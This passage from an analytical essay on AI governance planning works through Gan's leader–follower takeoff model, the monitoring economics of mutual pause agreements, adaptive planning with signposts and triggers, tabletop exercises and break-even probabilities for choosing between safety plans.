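where K is total computing power, x is the share of it that goes to capability research, and ε is one half, so quadrupling research compute doubles the speed. The term φ(F) is there because better models help with research. It rises tenfold between F = 0 and F = 1. With half of all compute going to capability research, the takeoff lasts 18 months, and the first half of the capability scale takes about 15 of them. Most of the danger therefore falls in a short period at the end.

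Danger is a hazard, the chance per month that a catastrophe happens now if it hasn't happened yet:

hazard = [h(F) + k(F) × dF/dt] × e^(−S)

Here h(F) is the danger of having models of capability F in use, and k(F) is the danger of each step up to models nobody has seen before. S is the stock of safety knowledge. A year of safety research at 5 percent of compute adds 1.03 to S, which multiplies every later hazard by e^(−1.03), or about 0.36. Summing the hazard over the takeoff gives H, and the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H). For example, a hazard of 1 percent a month for a year gives H = 0.12 and a probability of about 11 percent.

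The following country has its own capability, F_B:

dF_B/dt = own research + δ × (F − F_B)

The second term is diffusion, meaning ideas that reach the follower from the leader. In the calibrated model it closes 10.6 percent of the gap each month and supplies 81 percent of the follower's progress at the start. If the leader halts, the follower speeds towards it and then slows down, because there is less and less left to copy. If the follower's own research runs at a constant speed a and the gap is G when the leader halts, the follower catches up after

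T = (1/δ) × ln(1 + δG/a)

A follower always needs longer than its lag to catch a halted leader. In the calibration, a follower six months behind needs 12 months.

The invented example assumes that a rival L months behind catches up in L months. With this much diffusion, a rival six months behind would take longer than the trigger plan's eight-month stop to catch up. A rival three months behind would catch up in a little under four months by the formula above, so the plan would still fail in those futures. The plan's failures would drop from 34 to 19 with no change to its rules, so here the structure of the model matters as much as a change of plan.

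Gan's inputs are assumptions. Five are judgments from a worked example by the AI Futures Project: the 18-month takeoff, a 75 percent chance of catastrophe at full speed, a cut to 40 percent under strict regulation, the six-month lag and the 12-month catch-up. Gan chose most of the others himself, including the growth of compute and the split of danger between having models and improving them, then fitted the remaining parameters so that the model reproduced the targets. He describes the numbers as a scenario, not as estimates, so the percentages below are useful mainly for comparing plans within this model.

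### Why slowing only the leader can raise the risk

Gan tests several rules that a government could impose on its own companies while the follower races. A monthly risk ceiling slows development just enough to keep the hazard at a fixed level and moves the spare compute to safety. A research-model lag makes a company do its AI research with months-old models. Without a follower, the ceiling would cut the leader's chance of causing a catastrophe from 75 percent to 65 percent, and the lag would cut it to 68 percent, but with the follower racing, both rules raise the global chance of catastrophe.

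| Rule for the leader | Global chance of catastrophe if danger ends at the first arrival | If each country stays dangerous until its own arrival |
|---|---|---|
| Full-speed race | 80% | 99% |
| 12-month pause at the start, with safety research | 29% | 94% |
| 5% of compute for capability research and 25% for safety throughout | 41% | 86% |
| 25% of compute for safety, taken from customers | 57% | 99% |
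| Research-model lag | 87% | 97% |
| Monthly risk ceiling | 97% | 99% |

The ceiling and the lag do harm because they slow the leader late in the takeoff, when models are most dangerous. The follower then gets close to the leader near the top of the scale, and two very dangerous programmes run for longer. The follower's contribution to the global risk rises from 13 percentage points in the race to 47 under the ceiling and 36 under the lag. A pause at the start delays the leader while its models are still fairly safe and the follower's, in this model, pose no danger.

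The two columns make different assumptions about how the danger ends. In the middle column, the first country to reach F = 1 ends the danger from both, perhaps by intervening against the other. In the last column, each programme stays dangerous until it reaches F = 1 itself. The claim that domestic rules can raise global risk holds only in the middle column. In the last column, the ceiling leaves the risk at 99 percent and the lag lowers it slightly. The 12-month pause also helps much less there, lowering the risk from 99 to 94 percent instead of from 80 to 29. Anyone using these results should treat the choice between the columns as another uncertain factor, and probably as a driver.

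Slowing the leader too much causes another kind of failure, in which the follower overtakes it. A government that ignored the follower would put 0.06 percent of compute into capability research, with a 6 percent chance of a domestic catastrophe, but the follower would take the lead after about 13.6 months. The leader needs a constant share of at least 0.85 percent to stay ahead until it finishes. With safety research at its usual 5 percent, a 2.5 percent share is best for the world as a whole, with a global risk of 57 percent.

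A government can also slow the follower. Halving diffusion, for example through better security at the leading laboratories, lengthens the catch-up time from 12 months to 14.9, and if the leader uses all of the extra time to pause, the global risk falls from 29 to 18 percent. Halving the growth of the follower's research capacity, as chip controls might, lengthens the catch-up time to 13.3 months and, under the same assumption, lowers the risk to 24 percent. These figures don't account for what the measures cost or whether they would work.

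### Why an agreement can run out

If both countries pause together and continue their safety research, neither gives up ground. A 24-month pause by both leaves a 7 percent chance of catastrophe if the danger ends at the first arrival, though 79 percent if it doesn't. But each country could gain by secretly carrying on. Gan describes this temptation with four invented payoffs:

- 2.5 for each country if both pause
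- 1.0 for each if both race
- 3.2 for a country that secretly advances without an answer from the other
- 0.6 for the country that keeps waiting while the other advances

The payoffs combine a value of 1 for survival and 4 for strategic control with assumed risks and costs. For instance, the payoff of 2.5 is a 90 percent chance of survival multiplied by 3 (1 for survival plus half of the 4 for control), minus a cost of 0.2.

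The countries can pay for monitoring. If inspectors would expose a secret programme at a rate of m findings a month, and the programme needs w months to catch up, it escapes notice with probability e^(−mw). If it is exposed, the other country restarts and both end up with 1.0. Cheating therefore doesn't pay as long as

2.5 ≥ 1.0 + 2.2 × e^(−mw)

which means that the chance of escape must be at most 1.5/2.2, or 68 percent. This requires m to be at least 0.383/w. Monitoring costs each country 27m, and neither will pay more than the 1.5 it gains from cooperating, so m can be at most 1.5/27, or 0.0556. Both conditions hold only if w is at least 0.383/0.0556, or 6.89 months.

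Compute keeps growing during the pause, so a secret programme that starts later runs faster and needs less time to catch up.

| Months into the pause | Follower's catch-up time (months) | Monitoring needed (findings a month) | Payoff after paying for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.0319 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.25 | 0.0374 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.0445 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.0539 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.0667 | 0.70 |

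The catch-up time reaches 6.89 months at month 18.9. After that, enough monitoring to deter cheating would leave each country worse off than racing, which has a payoff of 1.0. The capability gap between the countries hasn't changed, so a government that watched only the gap would get no warning.

An agreement that "holds" in this sense isn't necessarily safe. At the minimum level of monitoring, a country that cheats still has a 68 percent chance of getting away with it. Even at the start of the pause, with the most monitoring both countries would accept, the chance is e^(−0.0556 × 12), or 51 percent. Cutting it to 10 percent would take about three and a half times as much monitoring. A government with these payoffs doesn't gain on average by cheating, but a planner who regards one successful breakout as a catastrophe should define failure differently, and by that definition the agreement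 fails from the first day.

Gan then changes the inputs.

| Change to the example | Last month in which the agreement holds |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never holds |
| Restarting takes two months | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Both countries do the same verified safety research | 25.5 |
| A secret programme in the leading country also speeds up as compute grows | 12.4 |
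| Follower has the leader's computing power, still six months behind | Never holds |
| Takeoff at full speed lasts 36 months | 19.1 |

Verified safety research extends the agreement because it makes cooperating safer without making cheating more attractive. In the model, this research cuts the risk during a 36-month mutual pause by about a third. Applying the same cut to the game raises the payoff from cooperation to 2.6, so both countries are willing to pay for more monitoring, even though they need less of it.

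A follower with as much computing power as the leader relies on its own research instead of diffusion, so its progress doesn't slow as it gets close. At the start it would catch up in 4.4 months, which is already too short for the agreement to begin. Halving the cost of monitoring would also help here, because the agreement would then need a catch-up time of 3.45 months and could at least begin.

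The length of the takeoff hardly affects how long the agreement lasts, but it does affect how much the pause helps. A 36-month pause by both countries leaves a 10.3 percent risk with the slower takeoff and 2.3 percent with the faster one. Whether a factor is a driver therefore depends on the outcome being measured as well as on the plan.

The 18.9-month figure depends heavily on the payoffs. When Gan replaces the original risks with those from his own simulation, in which a race carries an 80 percent chance of catastrophe, the agreement holds only between months 6.1 and 10.4. It can't begin earlier because racing is so dangerous that the leader would rather keep waiting than respond to cheating, and the follower knows this. In a milder scenario, where full-speed development by the leader alone carries a 25 percent risk, the agreement lasts only until month 0.1.

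The game also treats being overtaken as decisive. In the simulation, a follower that cheats from the start of a 36-month pause overtakes the leader, but the leader restarts on schedule and still reaches F = 1 first, in month 39.6, so cheating is tempting only if a temporary lead is useful in itself. The game leaves out false alarms, which would probably make an agreement harder to keep, and repeated renewals, which might make it easier.

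Plan A differs from the example in ways that affect the result. Its pause lasts about five years, and the growth of its data centres would let a cheater move faster, but its threat to destroy those data centres is a stronger response than restarting a race. A plan that stopped compute from growing during the pause would keep the catch-up time at 12 months and remove this cause of failure, but it would also give up the extra computing power.

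Most of these tests change one input at a time, and that approach would have missed the water agency's failure. The equations are quick to solve, so an analyst could run them on thousands of input combinations and search the results for a failure box. That would show, for instance, whether costly monitoring makes the agreement fail on its own or mainly when the follower is also strong in compute.

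### How rivals respond to a pause

In Gan's model, the follower races at full speed whatever the leader does. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the firms respond to each other. Under their pacing strategy, the firm behind always races, while the leader pauses until either safety or the rival catches up. The two firms hold back together only once they are level. A developer that stops should therefore expect to lose its lead even if the rival is willing to cooperate. The trigger plan counts every catch-up as a failure, which may be too harsh where the rival would then stop as well.

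Fudenberg and Koh also find that restraint is harder to sustain if firms can see each other's models only after release. A firm can then build a large lead in secret before its rival responds.

Countries might respond differently from firms. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, a preprint, model two states that each choose to race towards superintelligence or to pause. Racing carries an assumed 15 percent chance of catastrophe. The choice depends on the gap between the states, the advantage of winning, how uncertain the technology is, and how bad each state thinks losing control would be. Four patterns come out:

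- both states pause, because they see losing control as far worse than losing the race
- both race, which happens most easily when they are nearly level
- both pause or both race, depending on whether they trust each other
- the leader pauses and the laggard races, because it sees a chance to overtake

In a simulation, the rival's reaction therefore depends on how far behind the rival is and on what a foreign government believes, which no test of an AI model can measure. Roussel and colleagues cite open letters and opinion polls to argue that fear of losing control is growing, and so a mutual pause is becoming more plausible. That is thin evidence about what governments would do. It seems wiser to give the rival's reaction at least three settings (stops too, carries on, speeds up) and run the plan under each.

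The best experimental evidence on reactions comes from *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), which recruited people online and paired them as companies racing to develop a technology. In each round, each player chose Safe, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved them 1.5 steps and paid more immediately. The race lasted at least five rounds, and each further round had a 20 percent chance of being the last. The player ahead at the end won 100 units of the experiment's currency. But a winner who had played Unsafe could suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of this grew with the share of Unsafe choices, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent depending on the group.

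Before the experiment, the researchers predicted that a higher maximum risk would make people play more safely, and that people's general attitude to risk would affect their choices. But the 60 and 90 percent groups did not differ significantly (the researchers added the 10 percent group later), and attitudes to risk did not predict choices.

The clearest other pattern in 2,888 decisions by 338 participants was that people tended to copy their opponents. For a participant who had just played Safe and was level in the race, the odds of playing Unsafe were about 1.8 times as high when the opponent had just played Unsafe.

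The finding in the paper's title is weaker. When both players had just played Safe, each step of lead cut a player's odds of playing Unsafe by about a quarter. That result was barely significant (p = 0.048), and it was not significant when the analysis excluded each person's first move (p = 0.113). When a participant had just played Unsafe against a Safe opponent, the estimates imply that being ahead made them slightly more likely to play Unsafe again. The researchers acknowledge that all of these patterns came from exploratory analysis, so another experiment would need to confirm them.

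The game's rules may also have produced part of the effect. Only a player who won or tied could suffer a setback, so someone who expected to lose could play Unsafe at no risk. In AI, however, a company that is behind could still cause a catastrophe that harms it along with everyone else. People playing online for small sums may also behave differently from company boards or governments.

The copying result still gives some support for simulating a rival that matches the developer's last move. If the developer visibly stops, such a rival might stop too, leaving the trigger plan with its four overshooting failures. Copying can also work against a plan, because if the rival carries on, the developer will be under pressure to do the same and end its stop early. An analyst should therefore include futures in which the developer breaks its own rules.

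### Comparing 81 policies

The trigger plan has only three versions here, but the same kind of comparison can cover many more. Sytsma's RAND study of automation policy compares 81 packages of incentives and disincentives across thousands of futures.

The packages act on two kinds of automation. Horizontal automation gives machines tasks that people used to do, while vertical automation makes already automated tasks more productive. The futures differ in how fast automation proceeds, how much it raises productivity, and how much production tasks depend on one another. For each package, Sytsma measured the growth in income and inequality, the regret, and the share of futures in which the package met a target.

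All the best packages included strong incentives for vertical automation, whatever the government's goal, so uncertainty about the future hardly affects that part of the policy. It does affect whether a government should also encourage horizontal automation or restrain it. The better choice depends mainly on how hard it is to automate new tasks and how quickly automation spreads by itself. These factors are drivers in a slightly different sense from those in the invented example, because they separate the futures that favour one good policy from those that favour another.

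Many packages can deliver moderate growth. As the target rises towards growth fast enough to change which countries lead the world economy, fewer combinations of policy and technology reach it, even if the government accepts more inequality. For a government that wants to at least maintain past growth while limiting inequality, Sytsma suggests strong support for vertical automation and moderate limits on horizontal automation.

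The outcomes in this economic study are rates of growth, not catastrophes, so a government that chose badly could change course later, whereas a developer that released a dangerous model might not get the chance. But the study shares a practical problem with the trigger plan, because a government can't favour one kind of automation over the other unless it can tell them apart. Sytsma recommends developing measures that would distinguish them for individual firms or industries.

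## Revising the plan and choosing warning signs

The obvious response to a failure box is to change the plan so that it no longer fails under those conditions. The schedule plan fails in 28 of the 64 invented futures because the dangerous ability arrives before the safeguards are ready at month 24. If the developer spent more and had the safeguards ready at month 18, the plan would fail in 12 futures, and if they were ready at month 12, it would fail in four. In those four, models improve by 40 points at a time and the danger level is 30, so the first model has the ability in month 6.

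If removing the cause of a failure costs too much, the developer can prepare measures to limit the harm instead. It might arrange for power companies and hospitals to patch their systems at short notice, or prepare a way to withdraw a model within hours. The plan would still fail in the same futures, so a simulation that records only success or failure would not show the benefit of these measures. The analyst has to record the amount of harm too.

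The developer can also keep its plan, watch for the conditions under which it would fail, and switch to another plan if they appear. This often uses the fewest resources, because the developer carries out the second plan only if it needs to. But it works only if the developer can detect the conditions early enough to act. In the four futures above, the developer has no earlier model that could serve as a warning.

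### Plans with the switch written in

From the start, an adaptive plan includes rules for changing course. Walker, Marchau and Kwakkel (2019) describe one way to write such a plan, Dynamic Adaptive Planning, in a chapter of *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty*. The planners define success, assemble an initial plan, list the conditions it needs and ask how each condition could fail. They deal with some of these weaknesses before the plan starts. For the rest, they choose signposts, which are observable signs of what kind of future is coming, and triggers, which are the signpost values at which an agreed action begins.

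The method has names for the different kinds of action. The examples here apply them to the trigger plan.

| Kind of action | Purpose | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Mitigating | Reduce a harm that is certain | Do part of the safeguards work in advance, since every stop loses time |
| Hedging | Limit a harm that may happen | Test half-trained models, in case capability jumps are large |
| Shaping | Make a bad condition less likely | Negotiate with the rival to stop at the same time |
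| Defensive | Protect the plan without changing it | Invite auditors if the rival doubts that the developer has stopped |
| Corrective | Change part of the plan | Resume development if the rival gets too close |

Mitigating, hedging and shaping actions begin at once, while defensive and corrective actions wait for a trigger. If the agreed actions can no longer keep the plan on course, or if the goals change, the planners reassess the whole plan. They should also plan for good news. For example, a developer might agree in advance to end its stop early if work on safeguards goes better than expected.

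The other main approach, adaptation pathways, treats a plan as a series of actions over time. Each action meets the plan's objectives until conditions reach a tipping point, after which another action has to replace it or add to it. *Designing a monitoring system to detect signals to adapt* (Haasnoot, van ’t Klooster and van Alphen, 2018) applies this to the Delta Programme, the Dutch effort to protect against floods and water shortages. To supply fresh water to the midwest of the Netherlands, the programme will enlarge a channel near Gouda to carry 15 cubic metres a second. If that stops being enough, it can enlarge the channel to carry 24, build another inlet upstream, or accept saltier water.

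The latest date to start the next action is the date of the tipping point minus the lead time, which is how long the action takes to study, prepare and carry out. In an invented example, if the channel became too small in 2050 and a new inlet took ten years, the government would have to decide by 2040, so the warning would have to come before then.

Pathways also show which actions rule out later ones. Publishing a model's weights is the clearest case in AI, since nobody can recall the copies, while a developer that keeps them private can still publish later. Dynamic Adaptive Planning suits a plan that is basically sound and needs protection. A developer that expects several dangerous abilities to emerge one after another, each needing stronger safeguards, would probably do better with pathways.

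### What a signpost is worth

A simulation can show which signposts deserve the most effort. Suppose the developer can learn the true value of one factor before choosing between the schedule plan and the trigger plan with a five-month stop.

| What the developer learns first | Futures in which it still fails |
|---|---|
| Nothing, so it always uses the trigger plan | 19 |
| Danger level (D) | 19 |
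| Capability jump (J) | 15 |
| Rival lag (L) | 10 |
| All three | 10 |

Learning the danger level doesn't help, because at every value of D the trigger plan fails in no more futures than the schedule plan, so the developer would make the same choice whatever it learned. It would help if the developer also counted delay, because a high danger level makes an early stop unnecessary. Learning the jump helps because the schedule plan always works when J is 5. Learning the rival lag helps as much as learning everything.

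The best rule is therefore to stop if the rival is at least six months behind and otherwise keep to the schedule. This is Anthropic's policy of pausing only with a significant lead, where the minimum lead K is six months. If the developer also tests each model halfway through development, the failures fall from 10 to 7. If it also has the safeguards ready at month 18 whenever it keeps to the schedule, the failures fall to 3.

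The developer must learn the lag before the trigger trips, which happens in month 24 if J is 5 but in month 6 if J is 20 or 40. The developer therefore has the least time to learn it in the futures where capability grows fastest.

The rule also has the drawback of letting the developer carry on without safeguards when competition is closest. If the rival follows the same rule, neither company stops. The count of failures leaves this out because the example treats the rival's behaviour as fixed. A shaping action, such as an agreement to stop together, would address the problem, but monitoring the rival more closely would not.

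### Early warnings and false alarms

Haasnoot and colleagues list five requirements for a signpost. It must be measurable, and it must change early enough to leave time for the next action. It should give few false alarms and miss few real changes. The people in charge must find it convincing, and it must fit the way their institution makes decisions.

A planner who accepts a weaker level of statistical significance gets earlier warnings but more false ones. To see how early a reliable warning could come, the Dutch researchers simulated many possible weather histories with and without climate change, and asked when a statistical test could tell them apart. In a scenario with 4°C of warming by 2100, the test detected a trend in the yearly shortage of rain between about 2025 and 2035 in half the simulated histories, at the usual 5 percent significance level. It detected a trend in average summer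 river flow about ten years later.

Haasnoot and colleagues suggest matching the strength of the signal to the cost of the action. A weak signal is enough to start research or preparation, while a large investment usually needs a strong one. An AI developer could likewise start work on safeguards after a worrying but uncertain test result, and stop development only after a confirmed one. OpenAI did something similar with Astra in August 2026, when it tightened its controls before it had confirmed the Critical rating.

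Signposts near the cause of a problem usually give earlier warning than signposts that measure the damage. Sea level changes before flood losses do, and it fluctuates less for unrelated reasons, but flood losses are more convincing to politicians. Similarly, AI models' test scores should rise before AI-assisted attacks do serious damage, but a government may find it easier to act after an attack. The Dutch researchers also warn that extreme events are too rare to reveal a trend, so they use average river flow as a substitute for extreme flow. An AI planner might likewise count minor incidents instead of major ones.

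Combining signposts can help. Suppose each of two tests catches a dangerous ability 80 percent of the time and gives a false alarm 10 percent of the time. If the tests make independent errors, these are the results:

| Rule | Dangerous abilities caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| One test alone | 80% | 10% |
| Act if either test is positive | 96% | 19% |
| Act only if both are positive | 64% | 1% |

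Two tests of the same skill probably share some errors, which would make the gains smaller. Haasnoot and colleagues recommend correcting for this overlap to avoid overconfidence.

Abrupt changes are less likely to give a signal, and if a change is too abrupt, no choice of trigger helps. Planners sometimes have to act without waiting for a signal, especially when the action takes a long time and being late would be disastrous. Large capability jumps are a good example, so the developer should deal with them through earlier testing or insurance.

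### Who can see the warning signs

| Factor | Possible signpost | What the developer can see | What outsiders can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability jump | Gain from one model to the next | All its models, including unfinished ones | Released models |
| Arrival time | A weaker ability that should appear first | Its own test results | Published results, and models it lets them test |
| Rival lag | Time between two companies reaching the same score | Its own progress and the rival's releases | Both companies' releases |

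Even the developer needs time to recognise a change in the speed of progress. Each score on Epoch AI's index is uncertain by about 2 points either way. If the errors are independent, the gain from one model to the next is uncertain by √(2² + 2²), or about 2.8 points. At the usual 15 points a year, two months of progress adds 2.5 points. If the speed doubled, the gain would be 5 points, and the extra 2.5 would be within the error. After four months the extra would be 5 points, which is hard to attribute to error. Outsiders find out later still because they have to wait for the model's release.

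It is even harder for outsiders to observe when an AI ability arrives. Developers' tests can detect an ability late, and outsiders mostly depend on what developers disclose. In *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) report that developers' published thresholds differ substantially and that there is no reliable way to confirm that a model has crossed one. The Government Office for Science expects AI systems to become harder to evaluate as they become more capable, so a signpost that works now may later stop working.

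The rival lag is the difference between two companies' private progress, which public releases can badly misrepresent. Suppose the developer releases each model two months after finishing it, while a rival three months behind keeps each model to itself for six months. The rival's equivalent model then comes out seven months after the developer's. A developer that relied on release dates would think it led by more than six months, stop for five, and lose its lead. An evaluator with access to both companies' unreleased models could avoid this mistake. For a long agreement between countries, Gan's model suggests watching the catch-up time as well as the gap.

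Outsiders seem able to track jumps in capability and how far rivals lag behind only roughly and after a delay, and to learn that a dangerous ability has arrived mainly through the developer. A plan whose triggers depend on outsiders therefore needs to give them rights of access as well as good warning signs.

### What written scenarios can reveal

A simulation follows the rules it contains even if nobody could carry them out in practice. Writing the plan as a story can reveal such rules. In *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy*, the AI Futures Project challenges people who propose a policy to write a plausible scenario in which it makes the world better. At each step the writer asks what happens next, and whether every actor has already done whatever best serves its interests.

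The project found a gap in its own proposal this way. In an early draft, the United States and China agreed to pause before either had an AI that could code better than any person. The writers then realised that a robust agreement would need technology for checking compliance, much of which didn't exist. They added a crash programme to develop it, which also changed what they wanted governments to do now. An analyst who started every simulated run from a signed deal, as seemed reasonable for Plan A, would have missed this problem.

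Scenario scrutiny can also show that a proposal misses the main danger. The project's example is making developers legally liable for harm. In its earlier scenario, AI 2027, a company speeds up its research 50-fold with an AI it doesn't fully trust, while a Chinese competitor is two months behind. The threat of a lawsuit seems unlikely to change what happens next. Supporters can reply that liability deals with other dangers, such as misuse by criminals. The project accepts this but says they should then describe a future in which liability matters.

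The main drawback of a detailed story is that it makes one path seem more likely than it is. The project therefore recommends writing several. It also treats a good story as a minimum requirement, like a blueprint in a bid for a building contract. A reader commenting on the proposal objects that the question about interests assumes rational governments, and cites tariffs and erratic export controls as evidence that leaders don't always act rationally. That is a good reason to write at least one scenario in which someone acts irrationally.

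### What exercises can reveal

In a simulation, the agreed action starts as soon as a signpost reaches its trigger, but in a real crisis people first have to believe the measurement and agree on what it means. RAND's Day After exercises, in which people play officials in an AI crisis, can test whether they do. According to RAND's Rich Girven, by October 2025 his team had run 52 two-hour sessions, using nine scenarios and more than 1,400 player hours. That works out to about 13 people per session.

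The first report, *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025), covers six runs of a scenario. Participants heard that China would spend $200 billion to reach AGI within 12 months, and then that an American company claimed to have reached it already and wanted government help. They had to judge whether the technical claims were true. Their advice depended on how much time they thought they had, which depended in turn on how they defined AGI. Those who thought whoever reached AGI first would gain a lasting advantage wanted an aggressive response that would bypass normal government procedures. Officials could easily disagree in the same way about whether a trigger in a real plan had been met, unless they had settled the definition beforehand.

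European exercises support the same conclusion. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes three sessions in Germany, the Netherlands and France, each with 15 to 20 senior officials. In the scenario, criminals were using a fictional government-backed model for cyberattacks. Then a competitor released an equally capable model that anyone could download, so the officials could no longer solve the problem by restricting the first. Without agreed triggers for a national crisis, they spent time debating what they were facing instead of responding to it. They also had to rely on whatever the developer chose to tell them.

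A trigger must distinguish between cases that need different responses. In four runs of another RAND exercise, about a global cyberattack, Smith and colleagues found that participants wanted incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or a rogue AI. With a rule that started with "if a major AI cyberattack occurs", they still would not have known which response to choose.

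These reports describe what people discussed, and there was no comparison group. They show where officials get stuck, but not that an agreed trigger would have led to better decisions.

### Preparing for crises without a trigger

Some dangers may arrive without warning, so a government also has to decide what to have ready for any of them. Defence planners call this capability-based planning. Mengesha and colleagues adapt it to AI, using four classes of crisis: loss of control, concentration of power, biological attacks and cyberattacks. They look for varied scenarios instead of the most likely ones. For each class, they choose three either-or features, such as whether anyone intends the outcome, and look for scenarios that fit each of the eight combinations.

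Raters then consider each government capability, such as shutting down a deployed model, in each scenario. They judge whether it applies, whether the government could use it without special preparation, and whether anything could replace it. If it applies, they also score its effectiveness and side effects. The last step is to rank the capabilities under different decision rules. One rule favours capabilities that help in many scenarios without backfiring, and another favours those that protect against the worst cases.

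In a pilot, the team rated 13 of the 65 capabilities on its list, each at most twice. All but one generally needed preparation. Mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked at or near the top under nearly every ranking rule. The exception was a rule that counted only capabilities able to change the outcome of a crisis. Under that rule, mobilising institutions qualified in 4 percent of scenarios, while containing deployed models ranked first, at 32 percent. In some loss-of-control scenarios, 12 of the 13 capabilities had no substitute, so lacking any one of them could ruin the response.

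The pilot is too small to support the rankings, as the team says. If a full study also found that the rules agreed, a government could start preparing before settling its attitude to risk. The method doesn't determine when to act, so the government would still need signposts and triggers.

### Break-even odds

A developer choosing between the schedule plan and the trigger plan with early safeguards has to compare how likely each plan is to fail. Suppose its advisers give a 30 percent chance that L is 3 and an independent 5 percent chance that both J is 40 and D is 30. The trigger plan fails if either happens, which has a probability of 1 − 0.70 × 0.95, or 33.5 percent. The schedule plan fails if the ability arrives within 18 months, so it is the better choice only if the chance of that is below 33.5 percent.

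The advisers don't need to agree on the chance of an early arrival to choose the same plan. An adviser who says 50 percent and one who says 90 percent both prefer the trigger plan, while advisers who say 10 percent and 25 percent both prefer the schedule. If their estimates fall on opposite sides of 33.5 percent, they can ask forecasters whether the chance is above or below that number.

The independence assumption matters little here, because the trigger plan's failure rate stays between 30 and 35 percent however the two conditions are related. The estimate for the rival matters much more. A 10 percent chance that L is 3 would put the break-even point at 14.5 percent, and a 50 percent chance would put it at 52.5 percent.

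This calculation treats losing the lead and releasing a dangerous model as equally bad. If losing the lead is only a quarter as bad, the trigger plan's expected harm is 0.05 + 0.25 × 0.285, or about 0.12, where 0.285 is the chance of losing the lead without also having the dangerous ability. The schedule plan is then better only if the chance of an early arrival is below about 12 percent. Advisers who agree on every probability can therefore still disagree about the plan if they differ on how bad losing the lead would be.

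The same method gives a trigger for the rival-lag signpost. Let q be the chance that the ability arrives within 18 months, and assume that q doesn't depend on the rival. The developer should keep to the schedule if it thinks the chance that the rival is three months behind is greater than (q − 0.05)/0.95, which is about 16 percent if q is 20 percent and about 47 percent if q is 50 percent.

With q at 33.5 percent, either plan alone fails 33.5 percent of the time. A developer that always knew the true lag and switched plans accordingly would fail about 14 percent of the time. If its judgement of whether the rival was too close were wrong one time in five, it would fail about 22 percent of the time, so even a fairly unreliable signpost is worth having in this example.

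### Should probabilities come first?

A Bayesian would object that the developer should have assigned probabilities from the start. By choosing the trigger plan, the developer implicitly assumes that an early arrival has more than a 33.5 percent chance, and it is better to make that assumption explicit.

An analysis that leaves out probabilities still weights the futures implicitly. Counting the 64 futures equally gives L = 3 a weight of 25 percent and an early arrival a weight of 44 percent, only because the analyst happened to choose those values. Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge the same problem in their own method, where the choice of scenarios acts as a hidden weighting. In their American example, 12 of 15 national planning scenarios concerned terrorism, which skewed the resulting list of capabilities towards it.

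Defenders of the method can reply that the order matters. Finding the failure conditions first reduces the task from 64 probabilities to three, and the parties need only a rough idea of one of them. A single set of probabilities can also hide the fact that people disagree. Lempert and two colleagues gave a 2013 RAND paper the title *Is it ethical to use a single probability density function?*

Asking for probabilities early can also exclude a danger before anyone has thought about how to respond. According to Mengesha and colleagues, the UK's National Security Risk Assessment leaves out emerging risks more than two years away and risks below a 1-in-100,000-year likelihood. They also cite influenza, which topped the UK's risk register from 2008 to 2020. UK preparations didn't allow for people without symptoms spreading a disease, as happened with COVID-19. But the example is weak evidence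 against using probabilities, because the register rightly put a pandemic at the top. The planners prepared for too narrow a version of it, and a Bayesian could also have tested more versions.

The Government Office for Science left likelihoods out of its five AI scenarios because it held that calculating probabilities can't resolve deep uncertainty. That is reasonable for scenarios that many departments share. But a department that has to divide a budget between precautions will still give some futures more weight than others, and should probably write those weights down. The Bayesian is right that a final choice involves probabilities, but there are good reasons to find out which ones matter before arguing about them.

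### Testing scenarios against forecasts

There is little experimental evidence on whether scenarios help people make better decisions. Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues (2015) searched the literature and found only three experiments on whether scenario planning affects managers' judgement, all with students. Two measured its effect on confidence and reached opposite conclusions. In the third, scenarios made participants less sensitive to how a choice was worded and led them to rate their own decisions more highly.

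*Testing the Scenario Hypothesis* (Gong, Lempert and colleagues, 2017) compared scenarios with forecasts. Participants used a decision-support tool to recommend a fishery management strategy that met several goals under great uncertainty. The tool encouraged them to explore many options, and it presented scenarios to one group and forecasts to the other. The scenario group chose strategies that performed well across the full range of uncertainty significantly more often, apparently because they paid more attention to the worst cases.

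The experiment gave less support to another idea behind the project, that scenarios help people restructure a decision by designing additional and adaptive options. Earlier work had suggested this, according to the Center for Research on Environmental Decisions' *Testing the Scenario Hypothesis*, a description of the research plan. Both groups in the experiment explored the options in similar ways, and only their final choices differed.

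Choosing a robust strategy may mean giving up a lot for little protection if the worst cases are very unlikely. The experiment shows that the way an analyst presents uncertainty can change the decision, so a company board should probably see both the failure conditions and the break-even odds before it chooses a plan.
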